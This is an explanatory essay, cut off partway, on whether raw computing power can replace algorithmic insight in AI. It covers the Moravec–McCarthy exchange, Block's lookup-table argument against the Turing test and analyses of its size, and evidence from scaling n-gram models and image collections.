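# Brute-force computation as a route to human-like machine intelligence: the case for and against hardware alone

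## What it means to replace insight with computing power

Brute force means solving a problem mainly by doing more computation or storing more data, with few ideas specific to the problem. A thief who tries every combination on a lock is using brute force, while one who knows how the lock works may need only a few turns. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since the 1950s about how far brute force can take a machine towards perception, language and reasoning. The strongest position, the hardware-alone thesis, is that more computing power is enough for human-like machine intelligence, with no major new idea about method. A very different view is that computers have been fast enough for decades, but nobody has known how to program them.

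In May 1976, Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford University, compared the computers then used for AI with animal nervous systems in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). He found the computers too slow by a factor of about a million, an estimate based partly on the workload of the human eye. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and he argued that most AI problems had "known brute force solutions" that were impractical only because the hardware was too weak. He thought this gap was distorting the whole field, because researchers were spending their effort on methods that needed little computation, even though they sometimes had no evidence that such methods existed.

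John McCarthy, a founder of AI research whom Moravec thanked in the essay's acknowledgements, responded with short notes dated seventeen days after the essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted the essay's conclusions in general, questioned its arithmetic about vision, and called its sentence on known brute-force solutions "simply false".

### Sufficiency, necessity and the shortest path

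In the first two paragraphs of his notes, McCarthy separated three claims that are easily confused. The first, sufficiency, is that enough computing power, added to existing ideas, will produce human-level intelligence. McCarthy saw no guarantee of that even with a billion times the processing power of 1976, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. The second, necessity, is that human-level intelligence requires far more power. McCarthy rejected this because he thought the computers of the day, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision. The third is that the quickest route to AI includes more power. McCarthy conceded that it might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

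There is no contradiction here. A resource can be neither enough nor indispensable and still save people decades of work.

The following sections test these three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. The sufficiency claim gains support if an old method acquires new abilities when run on a much bigger machine with nothing else changed, and loses support if the method stops improving. A program that does a human task on a small computer counts against the necessity claim, at least for that task. Testing the shortest-path claim requires comparing the gains from extra hardware with the gains from extra thought.

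McCarthy held his view on necessity for half a century. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) granted that existing machines might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier, almost exactly the time of his exchange with Moravec, had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that, in general, when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers don't understand the mechanisms that would let it do the task efficiently.

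That rule assumes that an efficient mechanism exists, an assumption Moravec had complained about in 1976. Perhaps seeing requires a lot of computation, in brains as well as in machines. In that case, we would learn nothing about a vision program's designers from how much computing power it needs. McCarthy did not have an efficient program and Moravec never listed his brute-force ones, so neither man could settle the point by producing a program.

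Their different areas of research may explain some of this. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, recalled that AI laboratories commonly believed their existing computers could master any human skill, given the right program. The belief was defensible for people who wrote reasoning and game-playing programs, which performed at modest human levels. People in vision and robotics had a different impression, because a single image filled their computers' memory, just scanning it took seconds, and serious analysis took hours.

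McCarthy had the stronger argument about the "known" solutions, and the 1955 proposal contains a reason that he did not give in his notes. Some problems are well defined, meaning that a machine can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Such a test is now called a verifier. McCarthy and his colleagues observed that a computer can solve these problems by trying all possible answers in order, a method they called inefficient but which is at least a complete procedure. Chess has something close to a verifier, because the rules settle who has won. Nobody in 1976 could write down a mechanical test for a good translation or a correct description of a photograph, so even a machine a billion times faster could not have applied the method to those problems. Moravec still repeated the sentence word for word in a 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*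 (Moravec, 1976). However, his forecast of thinking machines did depend on software keeping pace, which he expected to become easier because big computers are great programming aids.

### The flight analogy

Moravec took his slogan from the history of aircraft. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. He argued that nature had also shown that intelligence was possible, and more than once, since octopuses and birds had evolved clever behaviour independently. He gave Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example of flight with too little power for its weight. With plenty of power, he argued, even a shingle will fly, and engineers then learn the finer points of lift and turbulence from poor aeroplanes that at least get off the ground.

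McCarthy shared the general optimism but distrusted arguments from animals to machines. Not every possible design is one that evolution could have reached, he pointed out, so the fact that animals think with networks of nerve cells is no argument for building machines that way. (He allowed that he might have misunderstood what Moravec meant.)

Langley's later career complicates the analogy. He was Secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, and after his unpiloted models flew in 1896, he set out to build a version that could carry a person. According to *Langley Aerodrome A*, a text drawn from the National Air and Space Museum, he merely scaled up the models and gave most of his attention to the engine, which produced 52.4 horsepower. But the aerodynamics, structure and control system of the small craft did not suit a large one, and the machine crashed on takeoff in October 1903 and again on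 December 8. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* calls the result "a remarkable engine and a plane that wouldn’t fly". Nine days after the second crash, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts, the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk, using an engine that produced about 12 horsepower.

A defender of Moravec could point out that the launch mechanism, which Langley blamed, was partly at fault, and that in 1914 a team under Glenn Curtiss, a rival of the Wrights, made a few short hops in the old machine. But Langley's engine had more than four times the horsepower of the Wrights', and his aircraft still crashed into the Potomac River. The case fits the claim that powered flight needs an adequate engine, but not the claim that an engine is enough.

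### What Moravec actually argued

Moravec's reasoning is more careful than the slogan. He complained that researchers could not try most of their ideas because their machines were too slow. With more computing power, they could compare several wasteful schemes by experiment, and the results would often suggest improvements, some of them revolutionary. Better machines would also make better tools, and each gain would in turn improve the systems that produced it. Programs for symbolic algebra would speed up theoretical work, and compilers (programs that translate what a programmer writes into machine instructions) could use computation to produce efficient code that people would otherwise have to write by hand.

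He gave a rough estimate of how much computing power it took to save programmers' effort in one case. Programs were easier to write in Lisp, a language that AI researchers favoured, than in machine code, but interpreted Lisp needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power to do the same image processing. A laboratory with power to spare could use Lisp anyway and free its programmers' time for other work.

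Moravec expected this approach to produce systems as efficient and clever as any that theorists would design, rather than brute-force machines, and to produce them sooner because machines would have done more of the labour. He wrote that the problems of AI were matters of engineering, scale and complexity, and would yield to incremental improvements and "occasional insights into sub-problems". This is a good deal weaker than the hardware-alone thesis, which holds that no major new idea is needed. Moravec in 1976 left room for revolutionary ideas, which he thought come from trying things. His argument is therefore about whether computing power is necessary and, above all, whether it offers the shortest path, although in the two sentences people remember, about known solutions and about anything flying, he asserts that it is sufficient.

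Moravec's position later shifted. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) credited the rise of computer chess to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful scoring of positions, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the move sequences that machines could explore. Two years later he wrote that his own route to intelligent robots, through many small engineering steps, "demands no great theories or insights", though they could help.

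Later readers have tended to take the strong version. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) revived the 1976 essay under the name "Compute Theory of Everything" and placed it beside Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in favour of general methods that exploit computation. Samuel Albanie's view drew on his work as a vision researcher at Oxford. He had spent months hand-designing network structures, and in early 2021 a simple system trained with vastly more computation beat them. This is one person's experience in one field. It shows which approach won, but the simple system still used a learning method that somebody had to invent.

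### Counting power and counting ideas

An algorithm is an exact list of steps that takes a machine from an input to an output. An operation is one elementary step, such as adding or comparing two numbers. Suppose a computer holds a million names in alphabetical order. An algorithm that reads from the top may need a million comparisons to find one name. Another algorithm checks the middle of the list, discards the half where the name cannot be, and repeats, which takes about twenty comparisons. Repeated halving is an algorithmic insight, an idea about method that lets a machine do the same task with less computation or do a task it could not do before. Without that insight, the first algorithm would need a computer about fifty thousand times faster to match the second.

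Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The PDP-10, the usual AI computer of the 1970s, ran at just under one MIPS. The common unit today is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures total work, and FLOP/s measures how much a machine does each second.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal step. In 1976 Moravec found that the price of an electronic function had been falling by a factor of ten every five years. At that rate, a fixed budget buys a hundred times as much after ten years and a million times as much after thirty. The work needed to solve a problem can also grow exponentially. Adding a ten-position dial to a combination lock multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so a computer search that tries them all needs five more years of hardware progress to finish in the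 same time on the same budget.

Much of the recent evidence comes from neural networks, programs built from many simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. A typical unit takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ as inputs and computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is a simple fixed function. The adjustable numbers, w₁ to wₙ and b, are the unit's parameters. The sum costs about n multiplications and n additions, so a plain network that uses each parameter once spends roughly two FLOP per parameter in going from input to output.

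Training sets the network's parameters. The computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Answering means running the trained network on a new input. Training compute and answer-time compute are separate, so, as Moravec saw in 1998, a large computer at a factory can do the training once and every robot can run a copy of the result on a modest processor.

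He also gave a small, clear example of computing power replacing a particular kind of insight. Programs that read printed text became good at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typestyles from examples. Programmers no longer had to work out which strokes mattered, though they still needed a procedure for learning.

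### Where the power can go

Computing power can replace insight in six main ways. The crudest is to compute the right output for every possible input in advance and store the results in a lookup table. A program can instead store many examples and treat each new case like the most similar stored one. A program can also search without stored examples, generating possible answers or moves and checking them until it finds one that works. Someone who does not understand the brain might still copy one, neuron by neuron, into a simulation detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. With a general learning method, the programmer supplies a network and data, and computation finds the parameters. Finally, a finished model can use more computation on each answer, by working through more steps or making several attempts.

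## Storing every answer in advance

A machine that uses a lookup table never has to work anything out. Someone with a printed table of square roots can give the root of 7 without knowing how to calculate it. If a table could do the same for conversation, a machine with enough storage would talk like a person, and its builders would not have to discover anything about how people think.

Conversation is the usual test case because of the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and the machine passes if, over repeated trials, judges do no better than chance at telling the two apart. Turing considered passing a sufficient but not necessary sign of intelligence.

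### A reply to every remark

*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) traces the idea of a conversation table to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They objected in 1956 that a designer could, in principle, give a machine a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible inputs. With "a suitable dictionary", the machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without fitting our ordinary idea of it.

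The philosopher Ned Block developed that sketch into a full argument in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes two versions of Block's machine. In the first, the builders imagine every possible hour-long typed conversation, keep those in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person, and store them as a list. When the judge types a message, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine discards every conversation that doesn't match the exchange so far, picks one of the rest and types its fourth line. It repeats this process until the hour is over.

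The second version does the same job with a tree. The tree starts with a branch for every opening message the judge could send. Each branch leads to exactly one reply, which the programmers might model on what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have said. The tree then forks again below that reply, with a branch for every possible second message, and so on. In McDermott's example, the judge remarks on the sunshine, and the machine follows that branch to a reply about a forecast of rain. The judge then admits to lying, and the machine follows another branch to a joke about having passed the first part of the test, which makes sense only at that place in the tree.

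Block's machine does not save details from the conversation. If the judge gives his name as Pradeep and asks for it half an hour later, an ordinary program would have saved the name and would print it. Block's machine answers correctly because its builders stored one enormous subtree beneath the message containing "Pradeep" and another, identical except for the name, beneath the message containing "Michio".

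McDermott points out some conditions the thought experiment needs. The test must have a fixed time limit, or a finite table would not be enough. Judges must not compare notes, because the tree gives identical replies to identical messages. Each stored reply also needs a record of when to type each character, since a real aunt would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

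### The size of the tree

McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, also estimated how big the tree would be. He limits each message to 500 characters. With 95 characters to choose from, including the space, the judge could type 95⁵⁰⁰ different first messages, or about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so he allows only messages built from the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation. That still leaves about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages. For comparison, the observable universe could hold only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes one Planck length (roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres) on a side.

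Those branches cover only the first message. Over fifty exchanges the count becomes (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰, which is 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently a slip, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) Computer scientists call this a combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of cases grows so fast with the size of the problem that no hardware can check or store them all.

Faster hardware barely helps. Much of any English sentence is predictable from what came before, and Shannon estimated that each letter carries only about one bit of information, or about five bits per word. Even so, each extra word multiplies the number of plausible conversations by about 2⁵, or 32. If prices kept falling at the rate Moravec found in 1976, it would take about seven and a half years before the same money bought a table that could handle one more word from the judge.

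The computer scientist Hector Levesque gave a simpler example in "Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?" (2009), which is adding twenty ten-digit numbers. The numbers have 200 digits in total, so a table listing the answer to every such problem needs about 10²⁰⁰ entries. The method children learn at school, adding column by column and carrying, fits on a page. Adding a twenty-first number makes the table ten billion times larger but doesn't change the method.

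Block knew about the explosion and wondered whether programmers could delay it with tricks. They might restrict the vocabulary, let Aunt Bertha get confused now and then, or combine a small number of trees with the devices used in ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation by matching patterns in what people typed. He admitted that such tricks only delay the explosion, but thought they might delay it beyond the longest conversation people can manage.

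McDermott objects that the tricks for shrinking the tree rely on algorithmic insight rather than more storage. For example, a programmer who adds one storage location for the judge's name can merge all the subtrees that differ only in that name. This small insight saves more storage than any factory could supply. To shrink the rest of the tree, programmers would have to work out how people keep track of a topic, how grammar relates to meaning, and what a speaker can leave unsaid. Researchers in AI and linguistics already work on those problems, and McDermott knew of no realistic proposal for shrinking the tree without solving them. The tree is also too large for a language model to be an exhaustive table, however much text the model may have memorised.

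### How long a conversation the universe could store

A judge who talks to Block's machine sees only one path through the tree. Block assumed that no test of behaviour could reveal the size of the rest. Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks such a test can, with a little statistics and physics.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) borrows the statistics from interactive proofs, a method in theoretical computer science in which a questioner can use randomly chosen questions to become convinced of a claim, with a small, calculable chance of error. He explains the reasoning with a dartboard that is black except for one red region. Someone throws darts at random, and three-quarters of them land in the red. After four throws, the red region could easily cover less than half the board, but after a hundred that is very unlikely.

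For conversation, the board is the set of all possible sequences of messages from the judge. Let t₁ be the share of them that a speaker must be able to handle sensibly to count as having a general ability to converse. The judge samples k sequences at random and passes anyone who handles more than a share t₂ of the sample. The probability of passing a speaker whose true share is below t₁ is then less than

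e^(−ck), where c = (t₂ − t₁)² / (2(1 − t₁)).

Shieber sets t₁ at one half and t₂ at three-quarters, which makes c equal to 1/16. He correctly states that the limit on the error is about 1 in 500 for 100 samples and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. His figure for 300 samples, given as 1 in 10¹⁰ in both the 2006 and 2007 papers, is wrong. The printed formula gives e^(−18.75), or about 1 in 1.4 × 10⁸. Shieber says that, at his figure, testing all of humanity would be expected to produce no false positives, but the formula's limit would allow nearly sixty among eight billion incompetent speakers. Reaching 1 in 10¹⁰ takes about 370 samples.

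The slip does not affect the argument, because the formula gives only an upper limit. If a speaker can handle exactly half of all sequences, the exact chance of handling 225 or more out of 300 is below 1 in 10¹⁷. A more serious difficulty is that human judges do not choose their questions at random from everything that anyone could type. Shieber answers that a judge who adapts to earlier replies could, in theory, do much better than random sampling. He presents the comparison with interactive proofs as an analogy and does not claim a formal proof.

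A machine that stores only the conversations in the sample needs little space, but it would fail on a fresh sample. To pass reliably, it must store a large share of all possible conversations. Storing only half of them would not help much, because halving the table saves only as much space as shortening the conversations by one bit, or about one letter.

Shieber uses the age of the universe and the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region by its surface area, to set an upper limit of 10¹²⁰ bits on what the universe can store. He then raises this by eighty orders of magnitude, to 10²⁰⁰. Such a store is full once the number of possible conversations reaches 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 664, which Shieber rounds to 670 bits. At one bit per letter and five letters per word, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Only the judge's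 words increase the number of possible conversations, so a conversation in which the machine talks half the time could last about twice as long.

These limits change little under different assumptions. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover a conversation of about 800 words, still under five minutes of speech. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the table could fit in a space the size of a head. Shieber replies that the holographic limit applies however finely matter can be divided.

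Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit by accounting for communication time. A machine cannot use an entry stored too far away for light to carry it back before the conversation ends. The calculations published with the paper start from a deliberately generous storage density of about one bit per Planck volume. At that density, a store as large as the universe would support 36.6 seconds of speech. But a store with a radius of 36.6 light-seconds, the distance light travels in that time, would support only 27.2 seconds. Repeating the calculation converges on 27.1 seconds. Using the stricter storage limit based on surface area gives about 18 seconds.

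In a post on the "blockhead" argument, Shieber summed up the paper by saying that a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds", and that he assumed nothing beyond the laws of physics. But his calculations give a limit that short only with an extra assumption about engineering. For a store with a radius of one mile that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds. Without the engineering assumption it is eighteen seconds, which is still very short for a Turing test.

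### Who writes the replies

Even with unlimited storage, somebody would have to fill in the table. In Block's thought experiment, programmers do this, and he concluded that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is theirs. He compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies by passing on somebody else's. The difference he saw was that the programmers, unlike the person at the other end of a radio, never hear the questions.

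McDermott doubts that this difference matters, and he argues by small steps. First, an actor playing Aunt Bertha types replies to the judge in real time, which is plainly cheating. Next, a crowd of 10³⁶⁷ actors works one message ahead. Each actor records a reply to one possible message, and the machine plays the recording that matches what the judge types. The judge is still talking to actors, only with a short delay. A larger crowd can work two messages ahead, then three, until the actors have recorded the entire tree before the test begins. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes long enough for the machine to have thoughts of its own rather than recordings of other people's.

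The actors would also have to start again often if the machine was to keep up with current events, as Block conceded in 1978.

A computer could fill in the table instead, but it would need a program that can already work out what to say. Otherwise it would have to generate tables blindly and keep a good one. McDermott notes that the set of all possible tables includes one that settles every conjecture of interest to mathematicians and another that composes in the style of Mozart, though all but a tiny fraction print gibberish. A machine needs a verifier to pick out the good ones. The rules of chess provide one, so a computer can work out a table of endings by itself, but nobody has written a verifier for sensible replies to arbitrary remarks.

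Even with infinite storage, a lookup table could produce human-like conversation only if its answers came from something that could already converse. This requirement is a worse problem for the hardware-alone thesis than the limit that the size of the universe puts on storage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made a related argument as a parable in *Artificial Addition* (2007). He imagines a world in which people add by instinct without knowing how they do it. Their calculators rely on a giant table of facts about numbers from zero to one hundred, which experts typed in by hand. A calculator returns an error when asked for two hundred plus two hundred. Philosophers argue over whether the machines are really adding or only simulating addition. Progress on numbers around two hundred is so slow that the leading experts expect to wait at least a century for a machine that adds as well as a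 twelve-year-old. Some researchers hope to build one by having a machine read millions of arithmetical statements on the Internet.

Yudkowsky argues that the calculators only repeat knowledge that people produced by a process the machines do not contain, and that the researchers try everything except finding out what addition is. His real-world example is Judea Pearl's work on reasoning under uncertainty. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but much less so if there has just been a small earthquake. Researchers had patched together dozens of special logics to capture inferences like this one. Pearl's method, which represents causes and effects as a network of probabilities, handled them all compactly.

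The parable makes a good case against typing in facts one at a time. As an argument about intelligence in general, it depends heavily on the choice of addition, which has a short, exact rule that every reader already knows, so any attempt to avoid the rule looks foolish. The dispute is over whether conversation has a rule nearly as short, which both the parable and McCarthy's remarks about efficient mechanisms assume. Yudkowsky also goes too far when he writes, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." The text-reading programs that Moravec described are a small exception, since they learned from examples and generated answers nobody had typed in.

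### Whether the table would be intelligent

Block wanted to make the philosophical point that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its behaviour, and that behaviour alone is never enough. His machine behaves perfectly for an hour and, he wrote, "has the intelligence of a toaster". It does not matter for this argument that nobody could build the machine, because a definition of intelligence should cover imaginary cases as well as real ones. If one unintelligent thing could pass the test, then intelligence does not consist in passing it.

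Shieber grants all of this as a matter of logic but objects that the exception is too narrow to matter in practice. He adds one condition to Block's definition, that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and argues that any real machine that passes a minute-long test often enough will have met it. He claims only to have defeated Block's argument against the Turing test, and leaves open whether some other argument could succeed.

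McDermott disputes the part that almost everybody accepts, namely that the table would be stupid. He asks readers to allow that psychology might one day produce a program that models Aunt Bertha accurately and is as intelligent as she is. Compilers routinely rewrite programs into longer and faster ones that behave in the same way. One common rewrite replaces three passes through a loop with three copies of the instructions. McDermott gives a proof that a series of such rewrites would turn the Aunt Bertha program into Block's table:

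1. The original program is a loop. It reads a message, reacts, updates its store of beliefs and goes back to the start. The compiler adds a countdown, so that the loop has to stop within the hour.
2. The compiler replaces the instruction to read a message with a separate branch for each of the 10³⁶⁷ possible messages.
3. Inside a branch, the message is fixed. The compiler can therefore work out the program's reaction in advance and substitute a plain instruction to print the reply.
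4. The compiler treats the next turn in every branch in the same way, and continues until the time runs out. By then the beliefs have had all the effect on the replies that they ever could have, and the compiler deletes them.

The behaviour never changes, and McDermott can find no step at which the intelligence would plausibly disappear. He concludes that the table might be a bizarre but equivalent form of a thinking program that can run for only an hour, and that nobody can dismiss its intelligence out of hand.

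The third step looks vulnerable because the compiler can work out a reaction to a message in advance only by carrying out the program's reasoning about that message, in every branch. McDermott had argued that a table recorded by actors merely transmits the actors' thoughts after a delay. By the same reasoning, a table recorded from a program would merely transmit the program's thoughts. He answers, correctly, that the rewriting rules are mindless, but he also assumes that the program whose reactions they compute is not mindless.

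Neither outcome would help someone who hopes to replace insight with storage. McDermott's table may be intelligent, but its builders needed a working model of a mind before they could start.

### What follows from exponential size

Aaronson (2011) uses the table differently in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He distinguishes whether any program can solve a problem from how the program's running time and memory use grow as the problem gets bigger, which is what complexity theorists study. They generally call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does.

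Aaronson assumes that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious, which is a generous limit. A table of all such conversations is finite, so a program that passes the Turing test exists in the mathematical sense, even if it would not fit in the universe. Aaronson is responding to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had used a theorem in logic to argue that no machine can simulate a human mathematician. He replies that any argument that machines cannot pass the test has to be about resources.

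Aaronson then says that a critic like Penrose could instead claim that every program able to pass the test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that the table is essentially the best anyone can do. If that were true, the hardware-alone thesis would fail, along with most other plans for AI. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for the claim and sees little hope of a proof, since mathematicians still cannot prove much simpler claims about which problems are hard.

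The human brain is a counterexample. It has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, by Aaronson's figures, and it can keep up a conversation for much longer than a minute. If the brain works like an ordinary computer, then people already use a compact method of conversing. Penrose denies that the brain works this way, so the example would not persuade him, but it should count as evidence for anyone who accepts the starting point of AI research.

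Compactness also comes up in replies to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. His critics say people find this convincing because they picture something as simple as a giant table. They argue that a program small enough to exist would have to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason, which makes it much less obvious that it understands nothing. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to say that a program would be conscious because it is small.

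The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him that an efficient program for passing the test might exist, but that the work of finding it might grow exponentially, just as the storage needed to hold every answer does. A computer could then simulate a brain efficiently, but people might never be able to write the program.

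## Storing many examples and matching the nearest

Instead of storing the complete table, a program can store a large sample of cases, which takes less memory, and answer each new case from the stored one that resembles it most. The builders must decide what counts as a resemblance, and the program is of little use when no stored case is close.

### Predicting words from counts

A statistical language model estimates how likely a string of words is, which helps a speech recogniser choose between sentences that sound alike. For many years most of these models were n-gram models. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and the model predicts the next word by finding every place in a large body of text where the previous n − 1 words occur and counting what came next.

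Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives some real counts. The words "close the" occur 3,785,230 times with another word after them, and in 191,125 of those cases the next word is "door". The model therefore gives "door" a probability of

191,125 / 3,785,230 ≈ 0.05.

The calculation uses no grammar and no facts about doors. A longer match is usually a better guide, but longer matches are rare. In the same counts, "the" occurs about 23 billion times and "please close the" only 13,951 times. Adding "close" cuts the number of matches by a factor of about 6,000, and adding "please" cuts it by another factor of 270.

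As word sequences get longer, matches soon run out. English has roughly 100,000 different words, according to *using google as language model* (2006), a blog post on n-gram experiments, which makes about 10 billion possible pairs and 10¹⁵ possible triples. Most triples are nonsense, but many sensible ones will be missing from any collection. A missing sequence has a count of zero, and because the model multiplies the probabilities of successive words, one zero gives the whole sentence a probability of zero. Researchers therefore "smooth" the counts by giving some probability to sequences that have never appeared.

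Researchers put much of their ingenuity in n-gram modeling into smoothing, so these models offer a fairly clean test of whether more data can make up for less ingenious design.

### More data or a better method

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) wanted to improve a grammar checker. They first tried adding data, rather than refining their learning methods or giving them better clues. The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". They collected a billion words of English, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and trained four learning methods on larger and larger portions of it. The crudest method stored examples and looked only at the words immediately before and after the word being chosen.

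Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in data for all four methods, and was still rising at a billion words. Banko and Brill concluded that researchers should put more effort into enlarging their training collections and less into comparing methods on small ones.

The individual results are more modest than that advice suggests. Going from a million words to a billion raised accuracy on "then" and "than" from 96.2% to 98.8%, and on "among" and "between" from 81.8% to 90.2%. The thousandfold increase therefore removed about two-thirds of the errors in the first case and a little under half in the second. The stored representations grew with the data.

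Banko and Brill acknowledged that they had an unusual advantage, because any well-edited text already contains the right answer to every "then or than" question. Their billion words were therefore already labeled, whereas most tasks in 2001 needed people to label examples by hand. The two researchers tried to avoid hand labeling by training ten classifiers on a million words and adding cases to the training data when all ten agreed on the answer. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose to 97.2% but fell back to 95.9% as they added more. A bigger computer could have produced more of these automatic labels, but it could not have corrected the wrong ones.

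Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, soon tested the claim on an even simpler task, estimating the frequency of single words. Most estimates settled within a billion words, but some never did. Curran and Osborne concluded that researchers still had to pay attention to the statistical model.

The best evidence for the value of data came from Google. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), which produced as many as 300 billion distinct n-grams. They tried a deliberately crude rule called Stupid Backoff. If the full sequence is missing, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty, typically 0.4. It repeats this until it finds a match.

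Their 2008 patent application includes a toy collection of three lines: "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". The word "a" occurs four times and "rose" follows it every time, so "rose" after "a" scores 4/4, or 1. The word "a" never follows "rose", so the program falls back on how common "a" is overall, which is four words out of ten, and scores "a" after "rose" as 0.4 × 4/10 = 0.16. These scores are not true probabilities, because the scores of all possible next words need not add up to one.

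The best-regarded alternative, Kneser-Ney smoothing, uses a cleverer rule. When it falls back on a shorter sequence, it counts how many different words a word has followed, instead of how often the word occurs. "Francisco" is common, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess anywhere else. Brants and colleagues found that Stupid Backoff approached the quality of Kneser-Ney as the training data grew. With trillions of words, more of the sequences the program looks up have counts of their own, so it needs its rule for missing ones less often.

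Here storage does replace an insight, although the crude rule only approached the refined one. The crude rule also needed little computation. Google had judged Kneser-Ney too computationally demanding at this scale, according to *Estimating Large Language Models with KenLM*. The program documented there later built an unpruned Kneser-Ney model from 975 billion tokens on a single machine, a change its developer attributes partly to seven years of better hardware. Once the refined method became practical, there was less reason to use the crude one.

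In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman combined every improvement then known in one model and compared it with a standard model, trained on the same data, that predicts each word from the two before it. He measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. The improvements cut perplexity by 50% with 100,000 words of training text and by 41% with 284 million. Nearly three thousand times as much data therefore removed less than a fifth of the advantage of better methods.

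### The case for memorising

In 2009, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira drew a general argument from results like these in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*: "Memorization is a good policy if you have a lot of training data." Translation programs had once relied on elaborate rules about syntax and meaning. By 2009 they consisted mostly of huge tables of phrases with their possible translations, and used general rules only where these worked better than the memorised phrases, as with dates and numbers.

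Their explanation was that people care about only a limited number of distinctions. The number of grammatical sentences may be infinite, but for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to a closed set that covers what is needed. They also noticed that the successes had come in translation and speech recognition, hard tasks for which people produce examples every day as part of their normal work, as the European Union does when it translates its documents.

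Halevy and colleagues claimed that simple models with a lot of data "invariably" beat elaborate models with less. That may be true, but the comparison leaves out elaborate models with a lot of data, which Goodman's figures suggest would do better still. They also advised against abstract representations with no counterpart in words, because such representations are hard to learn and tend to lose information. The neural language models that later replaced n-gram models depend on representations of this kind.

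"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" says that a trillion-word collection could provide a complete model for certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model ...". McCarthy had said much the same about programming fast computers.

### Eighty million pictures

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman ran the largest experiment of this kind on pictures, published in 2008 as *80 million tiny images*. They asked how big a collection has to be before a program can recognise objects just by finding similar pictures. Vision datasets at the time typically held between a hundred and ten thousand images.

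They ran English nouns for concrete things through seven image search engines and spent eight months downloading the results. Pictures came back for 75,062 of the nouns. After removing duplicates and blank images, they had 79,302,017 pictures. They shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels, small enough for the whole collection to fit on one 760-gigabyte disk. In a test with fifteen types of scene, volunteers still named more than 80% of the tiny colour pictures correctly, only 7% below their performance at full resolution.

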